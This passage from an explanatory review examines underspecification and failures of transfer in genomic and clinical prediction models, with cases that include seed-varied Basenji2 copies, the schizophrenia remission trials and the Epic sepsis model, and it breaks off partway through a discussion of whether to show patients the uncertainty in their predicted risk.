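None of these comparisons isolates underspecification, because the models differ in design and training data. Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) tested for it directly in *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*. They trained five copies of Basenji2 on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Here the seed also determined which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. All five copies performed similarly on the held-out parts of the reference genome.

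On held-out reference sequence, the predictions of two copies typically had a correlation above 0.9. When the researchers turned the predictions into yes-or-no calls of whether a place in the genome was active, the copies gave conflicting calls for fewer than 10% of places, but most places are inactive and therefore easy. The table compares conflicts on a harder set, places where genes start and the experiment found activity, with conflicts over the direction in which a variant changes expression. Statistical analysis had identified these variants as probable causes of a change in expression.

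| | All five copies right | All five wrong | Copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active gene starts in the reference genome | about 60% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Direction of a variant's effect on expression | 29% | 16% | 55% |

The 55% figure includes variants on which only one of the five copies differs from the rest. When the copies split four to one, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, and when they split three to two, 6 do. Two copies therefore disagree on about 22–33% of the variants on average, compared with 50% if their predictions were random.

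Bajwa and colleagues then ran the five copies on the same 3,259 genes that Huang and colleagues had used. For 2,181 genes (67%), the correlation between predicted and measured expression across people was positive with some copies and negative with others. Much of the disagreement that Huang and colleagues saw between different models could therefore have arisen without any difference in design. For the genes where the copies differed most, the copies tended to base their predictions on different variants from one another.

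This is underspecification in the strict sense, because copies that validate equally well behave differently on the task that users care about. A variant either raises or lowers expression, so when the copies disagree about the direction, at least one of them is right. The pipeline can therefore produce a copy that is right about any one of those variants, but the developer cannot tell from validation which copy that is.

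Retraining with a new seed is unlikely to correct the predictions for the 16% of variants that all five copies got wrong. Shared errors are plausible on a task that the training data never covered, because the reference genome may lead every copy to the same mistake. Some of the apparent errors may instead come from the answer key, because the statistical analysis can pick the wrong variant. Agreement between copies is weak evidence that a prediction is correct, because when all five agreed on a direction, they were right only about 65% of the time.

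Combining the five copies' predictions helped little. A majority vote did slightly better than a single copy in 10 of 13 tissues with predicted expression, and in 5 of 13 with predicted accessibility. On personal genomes, the average was not substantially better than one copy. As with combined polygenic scores, averaging does not remove mistakes that the copies share, and it adds little where their predictions are close to chance.

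Google DeepMind has since made averaging part of how it builds its models. Gayoso and colleagues trained eight networks from different random starting weights, then trained a single network to reproduce their average prediction on randomly mutated sequences. The mutations also matter. When Avsec and colleagues left them out of the same step for the first AlphaGenome, its score for the direction of a variant's effect fell by 0.06. The final network gives one prediction per variant, so a user cannot see where the original networks disagreed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) now offers predictions for 9 billion single-letter variants. Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the model's certainty would make its predictions easier to interpret.

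### Conflicting predictors in the clinic

When a genetic test finds a rare variant, the laboratory must decide whether it is likely to cause disease. Most laboratories follow guidelines that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published in 2015. These combine several kinds of evidence, such as how common the variant is, whether it accompanies the disease in families, and computer predictions of its effect. The variant is then placed in one of five classes, from benign to pathogenic, with "uncertain significance" in the middle.

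Under the 2015 rules, laboratories could use computer predictions only if several predictors agreed, and then only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest level. Even good predictors often disagree. If five predictors were each right 90% of the time and made independent errors, all five would agree on only 59% of variants. In 2017, Ghosh, Oak and Plon compared 25 predictors on 14,819 protein-changing variants already classified as benign or pathogenic. Agreement varied widely depending on which predictors were combined, and was particularly low for benign variants.

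These conflicts are not direct evidence of underspecification, because the predictors differ in their inputs, training data and accuracy, and some predict different things. Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome on protein-changing variants that AlphaMissense, another predictor, had rated likely benign. A few of these variants are pathogenic because they disrupt splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins RNA before making a protein. Both predictions can be correct for such a variant, since one concerns the protein and the other the RNA. AlphaGenome was the best model at finding these cases, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.18 out of 1.

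In 2022, ClinGen, a US programme that sets standards for interpreting variants, replaced the vote with calibrated thresholds for 13 predictors of protein-changing variants. The researchers used variants of known classification to estimate what share were pathogenic in each range of a predictor's score, then set thresholds based on how much a score should change the odds that a variant is pathogenic. They assumed that 4.4% of variants are pathogenic before any evidence. A score at the threshold for supporting evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.4, raising the probability to 10%. A score at the threshold for strong evidence multiplies them by about 34, raising it to 61%.

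ClinGen also advised laboratories to choose one predictor in advance, so that they cannot pick whichever one suits a particular variant. This makes each laboratory consistent, but laboratories that choose different predictors can still reach different conclusions because, as with the clinical risk models, two well-calibrated predictors can score the same variant very differently.

Sequence-to-activity models are further from this kind of use. Calibrating a model requires many variants whose effects are known, and these are much scarcer outside protein-coding DNA. Li, Luo and Huang conclude that clinical use of personal expression predictions would require much stronger calibration and independent validation. Katherine Pollard, a co-author of the work on blood samples, told The New York Times (2026) that AlphaGenome was a long way from being a tool doctors could use to scan patients' genomes.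 She called predicting the combined effect of all the variants in a patient's genome "a much, much harder problem".

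## When a model fails at a new hospital, is underspecification the cause?

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital even if its developers found the best model their data could support. Hospitals have different patients and differ in how they measure, code and treat illness. They may also define a case differently. This structural mismatch is the strongest alternative explanation to underspecification, and it could account for many failures on its own.

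Differences between sites are an older explanation than underspecification. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) traces the problem back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which failed on patients from elsewhere. The model applied Bayes' rule to local probabilities, so rebuilding it from the same patients would have produced the same model. A few years later, researchers who found similar failures across three sites attributed them to differences in those probabilities.

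### Causes of failure between sites

Lasko and colleagues list six causes. They call a cause experimental if developers can avoid it with enough care, and inherent if it comes from the way clinical data arise.

| Cause | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Experimental | The model relies on chance patterns in the training patients |
| Information leak | Experimental | The training data contain information that nobody has when the model is in use |
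| Different definitions | Experimental | An outcome or input has the same name at both sites but a different meaning |
| Wrong question | Experimental | Users want to know something that the model was not trained to predict |
| Different prevalence of causes | Inherent | Whatever causes the disease is more or less common at the new site |
| Site-specific processes | Inherent | Staff differ in what they measure, when and how |

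A developer can easily create a leak by accident, for example by cutting off sepsis patients' records when sepsis begins but keeping the whole stay for everyone else. Only the records of patients without sepsis then include events typical of the days before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, and the model learns that these events rule out sepsis. Held-out validation will not reveal the mistake, because the held-out records contain the same leak.

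Differences in definitions can be just as hard to spot. Two hospitals that use the same coding system for laboratory tests may give equivalent tests different codes. A widely used sepsis model performed poorly at a new site at least partly because the site used a stricter definition of sepsis.

A 1997 model that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would survive is an example of asking the wrong question. Its developers wanted to know who could safely go home, but their data came from patients who received usual hospital care. In those data, patients with asthma survived more often than other pneumonia patients because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. An accurate model of those data must give asthma patients a lower risk, however many times the developers retrain it. At home, without intensive care, these patients would be in much greater danger.

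Site-specific processes are the same thing as the operational signals in the kidney-injury experiments. A powerful model can learn to base its predictions on which machine took an X-ray or which doctor ordered a test. Lasko and colleagues argue that nearly everything in a medical record depends on local practice to some degree, and they expect inherent causes to explain many failures. They knew of no experiment that had measured how much experimental and inherent causes each contribute.

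They are also sceptical of deleting the unreliable signals, because removing information that is not redundant should make a model less accurate. That objection does not apply to a redundant signal, such as the evening blood test in the worked example.

Underspecification concerns how the models that a pipeline could have returned would respond to differences between hospitals. It is not itself one of those differences, and it does not appear among the six causes.

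### Measuring the drop and the spread

Researchers can apply the retraining test to a real move between hospitals by running every equally accurate version of the model on the same patients at the new hospital. The invented AUROCs below illustrate three possible results. A uniform drop across versions points to structural mismatch, a wide spread between versions points to underspecification, and the third result is a mixture of the two.

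| Version | Original hospital | New hospital: uniform drop | New hospital: wide spread | New hospital: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

A hospital that bought version 5 would measure an AUROC of 0.76 with either a uniform drop or a wide spread, and the average over all five versions is also the same in both cases. But with a wide spread, version 1 loses almost nothing, so the original data could support a model that works at both hospitals. With a uniform drop, no version works at both, and the developers probably need different data or different inputs. In the last column, even the best version loses 0.06, and the versions differ by up to 0.15.

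A model's performance may drop partly because the outcome is harder to predict at the new hospital, for instance because its patients are more alike. Training a second model on the new hospital's own patients helps to estimate how much of the drop this explains. If that model also reached only 0.79, training locally would not have avoided any of version 1's drop in the last column.

However, successful local retraining does not reveal why a model failed. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* (2026) describes delirium software that ranked patients well at another hospital after retraining on that hospital's data. New data can correct either a structural mismatch, by changing which model is best, or underspecification, by revealing which models relied on the wrong signal.

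Chance can distort the comparison. With 1,000 patients from the new hospital, 100 of whom have the outcome, an AUROC of 0.76 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.06. Because all versions are tested on the same patients, chance tends to move their scores up or down together, so it adds more uncertainty to the size of the drop than to the spread between versions.

A uniform drop is also weaker evidence than a wide spread. Suppose the evening test is a simple yes-or-no entry, while the creatinine trend requires several measurements. Training might produce models that rely on the evening test whatever the random seed. All the versions would then fail at the new hospital, although a model based on creatinine would have validated just as well and kept working. Researchers should therefore vary the type of model, its settings and its inputs as well as the seed. If one version that validated equally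 well keeps working at the new hospital, structural mismatch is not the whole explanation. Even if none does, one that nobody has trained might.

### Tests at hospitals outside the training data

The thousand eye-pressure scores were tested in a similar way, but on a different population rather than at a different hospital. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models to recognise breast cancer that had spread, using tissue images from the Camelyon17 dataset, and tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with a held-out accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

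Structural mismatch cannot explain the worst of these results, since other models with the same held-out accuracy lost almost none of it at the new hospital. The seed was not the only source of the spread, which remained large when the researchers averaged each type of model over ten training runs. Design choices that made no difference to held-out accuracy therefore mattered a great deal at the new hospital. Randomly altering the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

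Part of the spread may come from the test itself. Images from the same slide or hospital resemble one another, so the test set holds less independent information than its size suggests. To imitate this, Miller and colleagues filled a dataset with altered copies of a few ordinary photographs. Results on new data varied much more when they did this to the test set than to the training set.

The 2026 kidney-injury study by Lee and colleagues comes close to such a test on patient records, because it tested several models at the same outside hospitals. On MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, the neural networks had AUROCs of 0.956 to 0.963 when predicting with no lead time, compared with 0.686 for gradient boosting and 0.630 for logistic regression. The gap between the networks and these simpler models was widest at the outside hospitals, so anyone comparing them only on held-out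 data would have underestimated it.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the networks transfer better because they can follow changes over time. At another outside hospital, however, one of two networks did better than the other with no lead time (0.864 against 0.818) but much worse when predicting 72 hours ahead (0.631 against 0.759). These comparisons are between different designs, which may not have been equally accurate to begin with.

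### The schizophrenia trials

One failed transfer in psychiatry has prompted much argument about its cause. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, 2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a drug trial. They used data on 1,513 patients from five trials with similar designs, with 217 predictors that included symptom scores, psychiatric history and blood tests. Their main method was an elastic net, a penalised regression similar to the LASSO.

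The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy among patients who were in remission and its accuracy among patients who were not. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Test patients | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
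| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 was overfitting, since it occurred within the original trial, between the patients used to build the model and the held-out ones. Accuracy fell by a further 0.06 in another trial, but the models had little accuracy left to lose by then. In *T107. Why Validation Matters*, an earlier analysis of five antipsychotic trials, Chekroud (2018) trained models on half of each trial and tested them on the other half. Balanced accuracy on the test half was between 48% and 60.6%, so careful held-out validation would already have raised doubts about most of these models.

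The *Science* study is therefore good evidence against trusting results from a single trial, but it provides little evidence about underspecification, because Chekroud and colleagues tested one final model from each trial on the others and did not compare equally accurate alternatives. The pipeline may well have been underspecified, since many different sets of weights would fit about equally well with 217 predictors and as few as 99 patients in a trial. But the study cannot show whether some of them would have transferred better.

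Training on four trials together brought no improvement, although it should have discouraged the model from using patterns peculiar to one trial. The trials also had different patients: 47% of adults in their first episode of illness reached remission, compared with 24% of older adults. But the models transferred poorly even between the most similar trials, so differences between patients probably don't fully explain the failure.

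Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*, attribute the failure to using too many predictors for too few patients. Past a certain point, each extra predictor adds more noise than information. They used 18 placebo-controlled trials with 4,634 patients, cut the predictors to 33 and combined several models. Mean balanced accuracy rose to 0.64 and held up in trials left out of training. It was 0.67 in a further 1,463 patients from trials that compared active drugs.

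Another pair of datasets gives a similar result. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models trained on either 594 people with established schizophrenia or 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. Within each group, the models predicted remission after three months with a balanced accuracy of 62.4% to 69%. When the researchers applied them to the other group, balanced accuracy was 63.5% to 65.7%, so the models kept nearly all of their modest accuracy.

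It is therefore possible to predict treatment response in schizophrenia across studies, but underspecification may still have contributed to the original failure. Using more patients and fewer predictors reduces overfitting, but it also leaves fewer equally good models that a pipeline could select. Combining models evens out some of the remaining differences. Hieronymus and colleagues made all three changes at once, so their improvement on real data does not show which change was responsible.

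### Does a better held-out score predict a better score elsewhere?

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from logistic regression to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out images against its accuracy on images from a new source. On many image datasets, though not on the tissue images, held-out accuracy is an excellent guide to accuracy on the new source. It would be a poor guide if equally accurate models often behaved very differently in new settings.

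Most of the plots were close to a straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. R², the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, was 0.995 for 1,060 models tested on a re-collected version of a standard set of small photographs, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Different settings, longer training or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

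This means that underspecification can explain little of the variation in overall accuracy at the new source. If that accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across all models, an R² of 0.99 implies a standard deviation of about 1 point among models with the same held-out accuracy. With an R² of 0.88, about what Miller and colleagues found for one group of wildlife models, it would be about 3.5 points.

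They also worked out why a line might appear. In their simplified model there are two classes, and the inputs for each class scatter around an average in the same way in every direction. At the new source, the difference between the classes shrinks by a factor α, the scatter grows by a factor γ, and the averages also shift in a random direction. With a large number of inputs, nearly every linear classifier then satisfies

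Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the stretching transformation, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% held-out accuracy falls to about 87.5%, and one with 90% falls to about 81.5%. All of them lose accuracy but their order stays the same, much like the uniform drop in the invented table.

The derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to how the classifiers differ, and that the scatter keeps its shape. If the correlations between inputs change, the linear relationship can break down. Miller and colleagues checked this by adding noise to photographs. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs, and 0.44 when the noise was uncorrelated. The theory is therefore least reassuring about changes in correlations, which are the kind that matter most in medical records.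 A change of hospital routine can cause them, since the evening test and rising creatinine go together at one hospital but not at another.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which models that did better on held-out data did worse elsewhere. Good performance elsewhere sometimes required giving up some held-out performance, and such a trade-off is a sign of structural mismatch. Teney and colleagues add that researchers who choose models by held-out score will discard the ones that transfer best, and so may never notice the problem.

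Even models that fall exactly on a straight line can disagree about individual patients, as the two kidney-injury networks did, because the line describes only their overall accuracy.

### Recent transfers that failed and held up

Results from 2026 are mixed. Hypothermia during surgery, a body temperature below 36 °C, raises the risk of infection and bleeding. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of 28 hypothermia prediction studies with 60,796 patients. The pooled C-index, or AUROC, was 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation.

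Yesil attributes the drop to overfitting. But overfitting to chance patterns should already lower scores on held-out patients from the same source, and the pooled figure was also 0.84 on the training data. Differences between hospitals are a more likely cause, perhaps together with underspecification. The two pooled figures may also describe partly different models, since a study can contribute to one and not the other. Many of the models predicted hypothermia during an operation using information from that same operation, so their scores overstate how well anyone could predict it beforehand.

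Models of delirium, a sudden confusion common in older hospital patients, have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* reports that the AUROC of a gradient boosting model for older intensive-care patients fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on an outside dataset. A model for surgical patients reached 0.86 in a new group of patients whom researchers followed forward in time, although the group was fairly small.

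The most encouraging result is from a study of 33,095 admissions outside intensive care, published in *JAMA Network Open* and described in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026). Researchers took a delirium model from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and tested it at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining it. The AUROC was 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second, although patients at the second were older and differed in their diagnoses and rates of dementia.

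However, both hospitals belong to the same health system, so their record-keeping may differ less than their patients do. Shared documentation habits are especially helpful to this model because it uses clinical notes. The researchers also tested only one version of the model.

Live use may have affected the score too. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes* (2025), the model alerts a specially trained team, which assesses the high-risk patients. After the model went live at Morningside, the average monthly share of patients found to have delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. If the study counted only delirium that staff had diagnosed, it included some cases found because of an alert but may have missed similar cases in patients without one. That would make the model's ranking look more accurate than it was.

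## What are the consequences when such a model is used in care?

A predicted risk affects a patient only if someone acts on it. The action usually depends on a decision threshold, so a disagreement between models matters most when their predictions fall on opposite sides of it. Riley and colleagues describe a patient whose predicted risk could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. If doctors treat everyone above 0.05 or 0.1, that patient gets the same treatment whichever model is used. But with a threshold of 0.1, a patient whose predicted risk varies only from 0.08 to 0.12 may be treated under one model and not under another.

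### Equal net benefit, different patients

Net benefit, the count of correctly flagged patients minus a penalty for false alarms, measures how useful a model's decisions are across a population. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, give the formula for n patients and a threshold z:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × z / (1 − z).

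The risk threshold for treatment determines how much each false positive counts against the model. Doctors who treat at a risk of 12.5% accept seven unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts one-seventh as much as a true positive.

The earlier example with markers X and Z shows what this measure leaves out. Of 1,000 patients, the 250 with neither marker have a true risk of 5%, the 500 with exactly one have a true risk of 15%, and the 250 with both have a true risk of 25%. The table uses a threshold of 12.5%.

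| Policy | Patients treated | With the outcome | Without it | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 28.6 |
| Model using X | 500 | 100 | 400 | 42.9 |
| Model using Z | 500 | 100 | 400 | 42.9 |
| Model using both | 750 | 137.5 | 612.5 | 50.0 |

The two single-marker models have the same net benefit, and both are better than treating everyone. But 250 patients get treatment only if the hospital uses X, and another 250 only if it uses Z. All 500 have a true risk above the threshold, so they should be treated.

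If the threshold were 15%, treating these 500 patients would do as much harm as good on average, so the disagreement would cause no net harm. Disagreement is therefore less serious when patients' true risks are close to the threshold. But doctors see only the estimates, and a patient with an estimate near the threshold may have a true risk far from it.

Barreñada and colleagues argue that benefit to the population is enough to justify using a model, even if an equally useful one would recommend the opposite for a particular patient. Riley and colleagues agree that prescribing statins to people whose predicted risk is above 10% may reduce heart disease nationally, even if individual predictions are unstable. But they still want those predictions to be stable, because most consultations aim to help the individual patient.

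### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a widely used model falling short of its reported performance is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's record software, and the company released the sepsis model in 2018. The model was a penalised logistic regression that regularly recalculated each patient's risk score. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

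Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model in an information sheet. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

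The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes much of the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and treated the moment a clinician intervened as its onset. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

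Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital needs to tune the model before using it. Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

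Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who "otherwise might have been missed". These patients, 7% of the 2,552 with sepsis, had not received timely antibiotics but were flagged by the model. The model flagged 18% of all stays, or roughly 7,000, which is nearly 40 for each of the 183 patients.

A second Michigan study found that the model could not identify high-risk patients before treatment began, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). When the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect infection.

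ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports a more favourable result from a randomised study of 598 emergency patients at one hospital. Staff saw the model's alerts for 285 patients, and the system silenced them for the other 313. Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics sooner. A model that ranks patients poorly can still help if its alerts prompt staff to act, although this trial tested the alerts together with one hospital's response to them.

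### The revised model

*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals train it on their own patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, with the scores hidden from staff. The table summarizes the main results.

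| Version and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original, Epic's figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| Original, Michigan (2021) | 0.63 |
| Original, Michigan (2024), before treatment | 0.47 |
| Original, four health systems (2026) | 0.65–0.84 |
| Revised, Epic's figures | 0.83–0.86 |
| Revised, same four health systems (2026) | 0.82–0.92 |
| Revised, Mass General Brigham (2026), three sepsis definitions | 0.85–0.94 |

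The revised model is clearly better, and this time outside tests broadly match the developer's figures, but the alerts are still a burden. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms do little harm.

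The AUROCs also make the model look somewhat better than it is. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients are easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall on the same definition of sepsis.

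The number of sepsis cases depends heavily on the definition. Among the same encounters, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases by the consensus definition, 3,881 by the definition used for public health surveillance and 2,366 by one based on the federal quality measure.

Nobody outside Epic could establish whether underspecification contributed to the original model's failure, because the Michigan researchers had only one finished model and no equally accurate alternatives to compare with it. The differences in definition and timing already explain a good deal of the failure. Patients differed too. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

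The random seed is an unlikely cause, because a penalised logistic regression gives nearly the same weights each time developers fit it to the same data. Epic's choice of inputs could still have mattered. To find out, Epic would have to build versions with different inputs, keep those that validated equally well on its own data, and run them all at Michigan.

### When a vendor updates the model

An update can change which patients a model flags even if its overall performance stays the same or improves. Wong and colleagues compared two versions of the Epic model, with thresholds set so that each caught 60% of sepsis cases, though not necessarily the same ones. The two versions could have caught exactly the same cases, or had as few as 20% of all sepsis cases in common. Of the 1,345 encounters with sepsis at Michigan, the new version could therefore miss anywhere from none to 538 that the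 old one caught. The totals that Wong and colleagues give for each version do not narrow this range.

Researchers have proposed measures of how well an updated model preserves the old model's correct predictions. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They were concerned that an update can raise accuracy but make what people have learned about when to trust the model wrong. Erkin Ötleş, Brian Denton and Jenna Wiens later adapted the idea to risk scores. Their measure is the share of patient pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. If both models have an AUROC of 0.85, this share can be as low as 82%.

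The closest measured case in this field to a vendor's live update is a research study. Pate and colleagues rebuilt their heart risk model with changes that would have moved millions of people in England below the threshold for statins, with little effect on the C-statistic. A vendor that made the same changes could truthfully report stable discrimination.

A hospital may also have to reset its alert threshold. The revised Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases with a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold, or kept its old one after an update, could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

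Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that anyone adopting a model should consider the versions likely to follow it. A validation study normally treats the model as fixed, and the study's margin of error reflects only the number of patients in the test. Sadatsafavi's team added the variation that would arise if the developers rebuilt the model on another sample. Their example is a model that predicts death after a heart attack, developed on 1,231 patients and validated on 1,717.

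The effect of rebuilding the model depended on the measure. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate, had a 95% interval of 0.91 to 1.34 for the fixed model and 0.67 to 1.58 when variation from rebuilding was included. Rebuilding accounted for 78% of the total variance in the slope, 36% in AUROC and 26% in net benefit at a 10% threshold. A hospital that tells patients their predicted risk therefore has more reason to worry about the next version than one that only applies a 10% threshold. But net benefit can stay stable while different patients get treated, as with the models using X and Z.

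### Who bears the disagreement

As with polygenic scores, clinical predictions are less certain for people with combinations of characteristics that are rare in the training data. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) expresses this uncertainty as the number of people exactly like the patient that a researcher would need to observe to estimate the risk with the same precision. For a predicted risk p with standard error s, this number is p(1 − p)/s². A predicted risk of 20% corresponds to 100 patients if the standard error is 4 percentage points, and to about six if it is 16 points.

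Some evidence suggests that the burden falls unequally. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, cite a study that predicted which cancer patients starting chemotherapy would need acute care. Predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for Asian patients, White patients or those in other ethnic groups. This is a single study, and it measured uncertainty, not how often equally accurate models led to different care.

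Ordinary fairness checks can miss this problem. Wong and colleagues found no sign that the revised Epic model performed disproportionately badly for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity. But two models could both pass that check and still give conflicting predictions more often for patients in a small group. One possible safeguard is to withhold uncertain predictions. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring an effective sample size of at least 10. However, the patients left without a prediction would often be those under-represented in the training data.

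Hospitals that use the same model can also miss the same patient repeatedly. Suppose a model misses 20% of patients with a disease, and a patient with that disease visits three hospitals with an unchanged record. The chance that all three miss the patient is 20% if they share the model, but 0.8% if they use different models with the same error rate whose errors are independent. Real models make overlapping errors and records change between visits, so the true difference would be smaller.

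*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary decision by one institution is not necessarily wrong, but that arbitrariness becomes a serious moral concern when a single algorithm excludes the same people across a whole sector. The original Epic model used the same weights everywhere. Training the revised version locally should make its errors less uniform, although a patient's risk may then depend more on which hospital they attend.

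One proposed remedy is to make the decision partly random. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue in a 2024 paper that institutions should do this when they use machine learning to allocate scarce resources. In the example with two markers, a clinic could do so without admitting fewer people who will have the outcome, on average. Suppose it has room for 500 of the 1,000 patients. If it chose them using either the model based on X or the one based on Z, it would admit 100 people who will have the outcome. If it instead admitted all 250 patients with both markers and drew lots for the other 250 places among those with exactly one, it would still admit 100 such people on average, and each patient with one marker would have an equal chance of a place.

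The main objection is that a lottery does harm once it overrides real differences in risk. Drawing all 500 places at random from the 1,000 patients would find only 75. A clinic can't be sure which differences are real, and another blood test or a doctor's examination may settle a borderline case better than a lottery. The argument also applies only to scarce resources, so there is no reason to draw lots for statins if there are enough for everyone who might benefit.

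The Epic model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so a new random draw each time would soon flag almost every borderline patient. The hospital would have to make one draw per patient and keep to it. Staff would also have to explain to a family that a patient had missed out by chance, although choosing between equally accurate models already has that effect without anyone saying so.

### Should doctors and patients see the uncertainty?

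Most risk calculators give a single number, but CRASH, a tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, also gives an interval. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 69%. Riley and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that every model should provide such information, though they don't think doctors should always pass it on to patients.

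Much of their argument is about the people who choose and approve models. Regulators or guideline committees who see very wide intervals can reject the model or ask for more research. A doctor can also see when a prediction is too uncertain to rely on, as some predictions were from the model built on data from only 500 heart attack patients.

Opponents, among them the statisticians Michael Kattan and Thomas Gerds, hold that the best single estimate is what a decision needs. Decision theory gives this view strong support. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average if

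p × B > (1 − p) × H.

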